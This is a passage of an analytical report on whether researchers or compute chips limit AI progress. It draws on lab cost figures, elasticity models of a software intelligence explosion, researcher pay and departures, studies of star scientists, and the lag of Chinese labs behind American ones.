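| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | $142 million | $183 million | $4.1 billion |
| Compute for serving users | $38 million | $9 million | $2.7 billion |
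| Staff | $48 million | $72 million | $2.9 billion, including other costs |
| Other | $86 million | $48 million | included above |
| Staff as a share of staff plus research compute | 25% | 28% | at most 41% |

Researchers' true shares are lower, because the staff costs include people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. R&D World reports that Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told an interviewer that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees".

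By a standard result in economics, if a company has chosen the cheapest mix of inputs, 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of costs. At a lab where staff account for a quarter of research costs and compute for the rest, 10% more researchers would therefore raise research effort by about 2.5%, and 10% more compute would raise it by about 7.5%. The equal weights in the first table gave researchers too much weight. With an elasticity of 1 and Z.ai's or MiniMax's cost shares, ten times the researchers would raise effort 1.8-fold or 1.9-fold, compared with 3.2-fold under equal weights.

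However, labs can't always choose their mix of researchers and compute. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that he had money but could not get enough advanced chips, so extra compute was probably worth more to him than its share of his budget suggests. The same is probably true of extra researchers at a lab that can't find enough good ones at the going rate.

Rising spending on compute is weak evidence about whether researchers can replace it, because a company with a fast-growing budget will hire more researchers and buy more compute either way. OpenAI's research and development compute was on course to go from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's planned spending on all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion,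 roughly triple the year before. The leading labs' headcounts have also been growing two- to threefold a year.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Much of this research comes from people who want to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research without new chips. Sceptics reply that experiments need compute, so even unlimited AI researchers would soon run out of things to test. To estimate this limit, researchers at Epoch AI borrowed an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of American factories. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, with this elasticity and equal weights on researchers and compute, software progress could never exceed about six times its present speed. He says economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings of between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

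Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of workers to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or more. Most also measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies reorganize their work to use whatever is plentiful, and estimated elasticities are closer to 1. A lab with millions of fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks to reorganize.

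Davidson also objects to treating the number of experiments as fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, so better software increases both inputs. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that count are those near the frontier, and that efficiency doesn't let a lab run more of them. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments must have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving.

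He gives more weight to an argument about the ceiling itself, based on what a lab could do with unlimited brilliant researchers and today's chips. They could optimize every piece of software, design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of small-scale experiments. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that these gains would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he suspects the true ceiling is above thirtyfold. That corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would matter little at first but could stop the acceleration later.

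The argument he ranks highest is, roughly, that there are several routes to better AI, and compute sets a hard limit only if all of them require compute-heavy experiments. Researchers might, for example, learn enough from small experiments or get a long way by building better software around existing models.

The symmetry of the formula gives Davidson another argument. With an elasticity of 0.71, unlimited compute and a fixed staff would also raise research effort only 5.7-fold. Training compute has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010, or a millionfold in a decade, and no lab's staff has grown nearly as much. If the elasticity were this low, labs would long ago have had more compute than their researchers could use and would have stopped buying it. This argument doesn't work against the version with near-frontier experiments, because larger training runs absorbed the extra compute.

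Davidson's reply about the past ten years is less convincing than it looks, because labs also hired many more researchers over that period, which could have hidden a growing shortage of large experiments. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also too uncertain to show whether it slowed. And if some gains appear only at large scale, as the experiments on the Transformer and Chinchilla suggest, a lab can't replace every large experiment with small ones. His ceiling of more than 30 comes from informed intuition, so someone with different intuitions has little reason to accept it. Davidson is uncertain himself, giving a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

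In principle, a lab could test this directly by giving randomly chosen teams more compute or more people and comparing their progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes randomizing compute budgets. It also shows that if compute has a weight of two-thirds in research and the elasticity is 1, the returns to adding researchers alone fall by a factor of about three, which is enough to turn an accelerating process into one that dies out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, informed by making this choice every month.

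### Research taste in forecasting models

In the formula above, ten average researchers count the same as one who is ten times as good. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If adding more people can't make up for a lack of this kind of skill, an elasticity estimated from headcounts reveals little about how much talent matters.

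Forecasters who want to include skill need an estimate of how much it varies. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, asked eight AI researchers to compare two imaginary labs, one where everyone is as good as the median employee and one where everyone is as good as the best. The median answer was that the second lab would progress about six times as fast, according to Forethought.

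Whether such a gain is possible with a fixed amount of compute depends on where taste enters the formula. If better researchers only count as more researchers, a sixfold increase in L raises research effort just 2.1-fold with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.71, and by 8% with an elasticity of 0.1. But good taste might also make each experiment six times as informative, because the researcher picks better questions and can learn the answer from a smaller model. In that case both inputs rise sixfold, and so does research effort, whatever the elasticity. People who accept the survey's answer must believe either that compute isn't much of a bottleneck or that taste makes compute more productive.

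Whitfill and Wu's model allows for the second possibility. It multiplies the number of near-frontier experiments by a factor that represents how well researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, the factor is 1,000. A constant factor drops out of the estimate, so their near-zero result doesn't show what would happen if researchers, or AI systems, became better at extrapolating. The result means that extra people don't replace experiments, but it is compatible with a few people making much better use of them.

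A lab with little compute could most plausibly compete by learning more from each experiment. If it had a tenth of its rival's experimental compute but learned six times as much per experiment, it would learn 60% as much as the rival overall. But that assumes the rival employs only median researchers, and the richest labs can usually hire excellent ones.

The sixfold figure deserves little weight. It comes from eight people's guesses about two hypothetical labs, and researchers may overestimate the value of research skill. The comparison also exaggerates what a real lab would gain from better staff. In most labs the best researchers already influence which experiments the others run, so everyone benefits from their taste to some extent. The figure also doesn't measure what a lab would lose if one top researcher left, because the survey's comparison changes the whole staff at once.

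### AI as a substitute for researchers

Researchers and compute have so far been separate inputs, but a lab can now use compute to run AI systems that do part of the researchers' work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't have started above 1%, or it would now exceed 100%. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the report, don't know the current share, and no lab has published how its research budget divides between people, experiments and AI labour. But growth on this scale suggests that OpenAI considers running AI engineers a good use of its chips.

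Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale on which ten times the compute adds about 15 points. Algorithms that are 10% more efficient add about 0.6 points. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, the new model makes research roughly 10% more productive. The calculation assumes that 10% more research effort then yields another 10% in efficiency, because efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year. The process therefore sustains itself at 15% per point and fades below that.

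Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their productivity gain.

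Even if the fourfold gain is accurate, it would overstate the effect on research, because it applies to the engineers' own work and not to the experiments. If staff account for a quarter of research costs and the elasticity is 1, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.4-fold, or about 2% per point, which is far below 15%. A lower elasticity would reduce the gain further.

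The figure is probably rising, though. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That measure overstates useful output if AI writes longer code than people do. The company also compared its models with its researchers on decisions from AI research. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence that AI is acquiring taste as well as programming skill, at least for decisions that a company can give to both models and researchers and then score.

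Progress could also come in spurts. AI is most useful where it can check its own results, for example in making software run faster, and less useful where a test requires a large training run. Suppose a model's training cost has two equal parts and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that part, the total cost would fall only by half, and further progress would again depend on people improving the other part.

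Tadepalli makes a similar point about research tasks. In his model, AI can do some share of the tasks and people do the rest, and the tasks can only partly replace one another. With the elasticity of 0.61 from *GATE*, a lab with unlimited AI labour could do at most about six times as much research as people alone if AI could handle half of the tasks. If AI could handle 90%, the limit would be about 370 times. Each further task that AI learns to do therefore raises the limit by more than the one before.

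To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Measured by the time a skilled person needs, the length of these tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. He combined these rates with the published range of estimates for algorithmic efficiency and ran 200,000 simulations, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as a probability and attributes 45% of the uncertainty to the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.

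The model omits experimental compute, so it can show whether AI could replace researchers but not whether the lab would then run short of compute for experiments. It also assumes that longer tasks are harder, but deciding which of ten ideas deserves a month of chip time may take an experienced researcher only an hour and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025) by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which evaluators rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human researchers' ideas. But a high rating doesn't show that an idea would work. They also cite *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), in which Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste and execution when AI systems attempted research on their own.

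If AI improves at execution faster than at judgement, good judgement will become more valuable, because each person who has it can direct far more work. But the number of AI systems that can carry out that person's ideas will depend on how many chips the lab has. A small lab with excellent judgement but few chips would then be short of labour as well as compute for experiments.

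## Surveys, pay and staff moves

In a 2022 survey, American AI researchers were more likely to say that their work depended on talent than on compute. Those who used the most compute, and so most resemble the staff of today's frontier labs, worried more about getting enough of it. Since then, labs have offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Such offers show that labs value these researchers highly, but not that talent matters more than compute, because a good researcher is worth more to a lab with more chips. Staff moves give mixed evidence. Meta rose to third place in one ranking after an expensive hiring campaign and then slipped back, while DeepSeek lost some of its researchers without slowing down.

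### A survey from before ChatGPT

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology policy, ran the survey in the spring and summer of 2022. It collected the email addresses of 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, then added 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). Of these roughly 31,000 people, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked at universities and 29% in industry.

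Ninety percent of respondents said that "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute and a similar share would spend the money on data. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

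The first of these results means little because the question's wording favored talent. Nearly every research project needs specialized knowledge, but many good ones don't need much compute. The budget question is better because it forces a choice, though a respondent who wants another programmer doesn't necessarily think exceptional people are scarce.

Respondents answered quite differently when asked what drives progress in the whole field. The table shows the share who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress over the past decade, or would do so over the next.

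| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

The respondents thought compute had mattered most so far and expected algorithms to matter most in the future. They ranked the number of researchers near the bottom for both periods, although half of them would have spent extra money on staff.

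People who already used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it, and CSET found that they more often said they would spend extra money on it first. Academics who used a lot of compute were the most worried group. But even these heavy users had far less compute than frontier projects use. The survey's top category was more than 500,000 chip-hours for a person's most demanding project, and so few people chose it that CSET merged it with the category below. V3's main training run took 2.7 million chip-hours.

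In AIhub's 2024 interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, Gelles and Kinoshita suggested that academics were less worried than expected because those without much compute had already moved into subfields that don't need it. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". People who have arranged their work around a shortage seldom report that it stops them, so the survey probably understates how much compute limits what researchers attempt.

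For these reasons, the survey is of little use for understanding frontier labs today. It also came months before ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% of the people on the list answered. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of staff at the leading labs since. The closest substitute is the AI Futures Project's survey of eight researchers about research taste.

### What labs pay

Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI says the American labs pay about twice as much even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. However, the ratio in its own figures is 1.75 to 3.5 before any adjustment, so the American labs probably pay less than twice as much in real terms.

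Top researchers can be offered far more. The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked at Meta for 11 years and then at OpenAI before co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025 Meta offered him a package that could have reached $1.5 billion if he received the highest bonuses and the share price did extremely well, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Meta disputed the reported terms at the time. Tulloch turned the offer down, joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving.

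The other famous case is Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer. He left Google in 2021 and started a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal worth about $2.7 billion and made him a co-leader of its Gemini models, as 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) recounts. The money also paid for a licence to Character.AI's technology and bought out its investors, so it wasn't all pay for Shazeer. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after returning to Google.

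*Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, written in mid-2025 by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, uses such offers to argue that talent has replaced compute as the bottleneck. It argues that all the large companies now have big clusters of chips and the next advance needs new ideas, so companies are bidding for the few people who might have them. The companies know far more about their own researchers than outsiders do, and they are spending their own money. If they will pay one person a hundred times a junior salary, they presumably expect that person to be worth at least a hundred times as much to them.

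### Why high pay is weak evidence

What a company will pay a researcher depends on how much money the researcher makes for it, which isn't the same as how much they speed up progress. Suppose a researcher's judgement about experiments makes a lab's research compute 1% more productive. Z.ai, a Chinese lab that spent $216 million on research compute in a year, would gain about $2 million a year. A lab that spends $20 billion would gain $200 million from the same researcher, solely because it spends more on compute.

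MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts Meta's planned spending in the United States at more than $600 billion over three years. Tulloch's $1.5 billion would have been 0.25% of that, and fifty people at $100 million each would cost less than 1%. A company with this much at stake can afford to overpay for many researchers if a few turn out to be useful, especially since it is hard to tell in advance who has good research taste.

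Competition also magnifies small differences. If a new model brings in an extra $1 billion a month until rivals catch up, a researcher who gets it finished one week sooner is worth about $230 million, even though that shortens a year's work by only 2%.

Labs may also be paying for things other than research ability. A new recruit knows which experiments failed at their previous employer, and labs use most of their research compute to find out what works and what doesn't. Hiring someone also takes them away from a rival. Pay also depends on what the recruit would give up. Tulloch owned part of a valuable start-up, so Meta had to offer enough to make leaving worthwhile.

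I would not dismiss the pay evidence altogether, because all these explanations assume that researchers differ and that companies can't easily find substitutes.

The evidence supports the claim that good researchers are scarce at current budgets, but it doesn't show whether the best ones speed up research by 2% or by a factor of two.

Junior pay fits the same explanation. Epoch AI guesses that higher salaries partly explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If labs with more chips can pay more for the same person, they will tend to also get the best staff, which makes it hard to separate the two advantages.

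Researchers with scarce skills have power as well as high pay. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers has challenged executives at OpenAI and other labs and influenced company policy. This suggests that executives are afraid of losing them, though they may fear the publicity as much as the loss of skill.

### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta is the best test of what a company with plenty of chips gains by hiring. In 2024 it trained Llama 3.1 405B with roughly ten times the compute DeepSeek used for V3, but five months later V3 beat Llama on most of DeepSeek's tests. In mid-2025 Meta paid billions of dollars for 49% of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work and began hiring from its rivals.

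The new group released its first model, announced in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. Its fourth, presented in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), came out on 2 September. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that the strongest version, then available only to selected partners, ranked third, behind two Claude models, on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. In October, Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reported that a newer model, Muse Wonder Full, had scored 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

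Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, which bases 60% of the score on tests whose questions or answers are not public. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, followed by Google. The table combines those results with scores from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), published in November.

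| Model | Company | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | DeepSeek | 33 |

Muse Wonder is the version Meta sells to developers, and Muse Wonder Full may do better. But no Meta model in the October ranking can have scored above Google's 50. Scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the choice of tests. One possibility is that Meta's models had done unusually well on public tests.

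Meta's Muse Ember scores three points more than DeepSeek's model and costs $0.14 for a typical task, compared with $0.60 for DeepSeek's. A company known for its spending has therefore beaten DeepSeek at its specialty, low cost, at least on this index. For open models, however, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) compares the company only with American developers, and Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek and Z.ai highest among models whose weights were already public.

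Meta's hiring campaign probably helped. Before the campaign, Meta had lots of chips but was falling behind, and within 15 months it had competitive models. However, it was also buying more chips and had put the work under new management. Its recruits knew how rival labs worked, so some of the improvement may have come from copying. The campaign was the most expensive in the field, but it has not produced a lasting lead, and Meta's Muse Wonder scores slightly below a model from Moonshot, which has far less money.

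### Departures from DeepSeek and Google

If a few people were responsible for DeepSeek's success, the company should have suffered when some of them left. *DeepSeek-V4* marks ten of its nearly 300 listed authors, only about 3%, as having left. The list omits anyone who quit before working on V4, and it doesn't show how important the ten were.

DeepSeek's output did not slow down. Its release list (DeepSeek, 2026) has five new models or updates between 24 April and 17 October 2026, compared with four in the same months of 2025. The company also kept inventing new designs, including those in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that shrink the model's memory, which came after the V4 report. Its position among Chinese labs is less secure. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) describes the August release of V4-Pro as an attempt to regain ground against domestic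 rivals.

This counts against the idea that DeepSeek depended on any one of the people who left. But the company was hiring and raising billions at the same time, which could have hidden the effect of their leaving. The most important researchers may also have stayed, since Liang was paying heavily to keep them.

Google lost better-known people. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, and Shazeer announced their departures within days of each other in June 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues in August to found a company. In October, Google's best model was eight points behind Anthropic's on the new index. These departures can't explain much of that gap, because models take months to develop and much of the work on Google's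 probably took place before they left.

Researchers like to join labs that are already doing well, so a lab's success could also be the cause of its famous hires. Anthropic, for example, was already doing very well when Jumper joined. Comparing labs that gain famous people with labs that lose them will therefore make those people look more important than they are.

Some researchers move so often that it is hard to say which lab benefits from them. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and went to Meta that August (Fried 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Andrew Tulloch postponed his departure from Meta until it had launched its Muse assistant (Albergotti 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Researchers take methods with them when they move, so even a brilliant idea gives the lab that had it first only a temporary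 advantage.

### Start-ups founded by well-known researchers

Start-ups founded by famous researchers are a useful test of how much talent matters, because the founders take talent with them but leave the chips behind. In 2025 Sequoia named DeepSeek, Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as newer labs that claimed talent, not compute, as their main advantage.

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four of its founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Tulloch went to Meta, and Metz, Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng went to OpenAI. Both companies have far more compute, but they could also offer more money. DeepSeek's V4 report cites Thinking Machines' work on distillation, but the start-up has no model among the top six on the new index.

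Safe Superintelligence is also missing from the ranking, but it set out to build superintelligence without selling products along the way, so its absence proves little. Character.AI had one of the most accomplished inventors in the field, but he and part of his team went back to Google.

The main exception is Anthropic. Researchers who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, and five years later it had the top model on the index. This is the best evidence that a small group of people can matter. But Anthropic also had a lot of compute. Its founders' reputations helped them raise money, and by 2025 the company was spending $4.1 billion a year on compute for research. Talent seems to have come first and attracted the compute, and both were probably necessary.

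Anthropic is also one success among many attempts, and people remember the successes. Dean's company, only months old, can't yet count either way.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Researchers choose when to leave a lab and where to go, so staff moves can't clearly show how much one person matters. Researchers' sudden deaths are better evidence because they have nothing to do with how well the work was going. No study of such deaths exists for AI labs, but economists have done several in the life sciences.

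*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It compared their co-authors with similar people whose famous collaborator was still alive. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall was larger among co-authors who worked on similar topics to the star than among those who merely worked nearby, which suggests that the star had been a source of ideas.

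A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), tracked publications across the specialties of 452 eminent scientists who died early. The stars' collaborators published about a fifth less in those specialties afterwards. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Because these outsiders write most of the papers in a specialty, the specialties did not shrink. The economists concluded that a star's presence had discouraged newcomers with different ideas.

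The two results are compatible. A star researcher matters a good deal to the people around them, but a field can replace what it loses, and sometimes it does better afterwards. If the same is true of AI, losing its best researchers would hurt a lab more than it would slow overall progress.

A rough calculation shows how much a lab might lose when a top researcher leaves. If Lotka's law holds inside labs, each of the top six people in a staff of 100 produces about 7.5% of the results. If one of them leaves, nobody replaces them, and everyone else's output falls by 5 to 8%, the lab loses 12 to 15% of its results, and a year's work takes about two months longer. That loss is serious in a close race, but much smaller than a tenfold difference in compute.

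The comparison has weaknesses. An AI researcher who leaves for a rival takes their knowledge to that rival, whereas a death removes it from the field. Biologists can often enter a new specialty with an ordinary laboratory and a grant, but an outsider with a good idea for frontier models may lack the chips to test it. This should make a star harder to replace in AI, though it may be easier inside a large lab, where colleagues already have the chips and know the work. The studies also count papers over many years, while labs compete over months.

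*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Felix Waldinger, 2016) uses another natural experiment to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities. It studies German and Austrian science departments that lost staff when the Nazis dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10% of the facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect disappeared as departments rebuilt. Losing star scientists did the most lasting harm.

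That is the strongest result from outside AI in favor of talent. But the departments taught mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a mathematician in the 1930s needed little more than a library. Frontier AI research depends far more on equipment, and a lab that can't buy advanced chips can't recover the way the departments could by rebuilding after the war.

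## How labs with little compute have fared against labs with much

Since DeepSeek released R1, Chinese labs have competed with American ones on roughly a tenth of the compute. They have mostly stayed four to eight months behind, and none has taken the lead. They should be about a year behind, based on how much compute usually adds to test scores, so something makes up for part of their disadvantage. Skill may be part of it, but these labs also copy methods that others have tested, and American companies accuse them of training on the outputs of American models.

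### The difference in compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

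National totals are a poor guide to what any one Chinese lab can use, because labs rent chips in other countries and some chips enter China illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought in $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. That is about eight times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in a year, but the data don't show which companies ended up with the chips. A tenfold gap is therefore a rough figure and probably varies a good deal between labs.

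### The lag in months

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Chinese models' lag behind American ones has gone up and down. The table below places each of four Chinese models between the two successive American record holders closest to it in score, and shows how many months earlier each of those two came out. The first three rows use Epoch AI's scores. The last row comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's analysis that relies on a preliminary score.

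| Chinese model | Released | Nearest American record holders | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini and o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 7.5 to 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1 to 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Each score has a margin of error of at least about three points, equivalent to two or three months of progress, so only the difference between R1 and V3.2 is large enough to be meaningful. R1 came unusually close to the models of labs with more compute. It appeared when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and took little compute, and DeepSeek did not get that close again in 2025.

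The most recent figure is lower. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models that anyone can download take to match scores that frontier models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of chips.

A short lag in months can correspond to a large difference in ability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the frontier by four months on average, and by eight points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of eight points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI illustrates the size of the gap with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The two measures differ because progress at the frontier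 comes in jumps, so a follower can match a four-month-old model and still be far below one released last week.

The gap in points gives a rough estimate of how efficiently the labs with less compute use it. Ten times the compute adds about 15 points, so a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and equally good methods should be about 15 points behind. The actual gap is about eight. The other seven points correspond to a factor of 10^(7/15), or about 3, so these labs seem to get about three times as much out of their compute as the leaders do. If the leaders actually have 20 times the compute, the factor is nearly 6.

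A comparison of two models gives a similar answer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148 in January 2026. Less than six months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times as much. Kimi's lower score accounts for a factor of 1.3 of that gap. If methods across the field become ten times more efficient each year, Kimi's later date accounts for another factor of 3. That leaves a factor of just under 3 to credit to Moonshot, though OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's compute and the estimate is speculative.

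All of these comparisons use public release dates, which probably makes the followers' lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company gave it to selected partners. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about five points better than Kimi K3, and projected in July that Chinese models would match it nine to eleven months after its April release. In the same analysis, scaling01 suggests that American labs spend longer on safety testing, which could add another month to the true lag.

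### DeepSeek's V4 and the choice of tests

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, estimated that it was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its report, V4-Pro looks about as good as models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that developers can't train for because the questions are not public.

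| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

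V4-Pro beats Opus 4.6 at competition mathematics but is far behind it in the last three rows of the table. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task. The nearest American model in ability and price was GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small models. V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. DeepSeek's well-known price advantage was therefore modest against an American model of similar ability.

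CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, concluded that V4 was no evidence of a shrinking gap. DeepSeek was further behind with V4 than it had been with R1, and it is hard to blame DeepSeek's staff for this. Few of the researchers credited on V4 had left, and V4 had a better design than V3 and used about three times as much compute in its final training run.

The same thing happened with Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on leaderboards from Arena, a testing firm, where K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, but scaling01 points out that the tests included none on cybersecurity or long documents and hardly any serious mathematics. By the same analysis, K3 was only about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' index but about five months behind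 on Epoch AI's.

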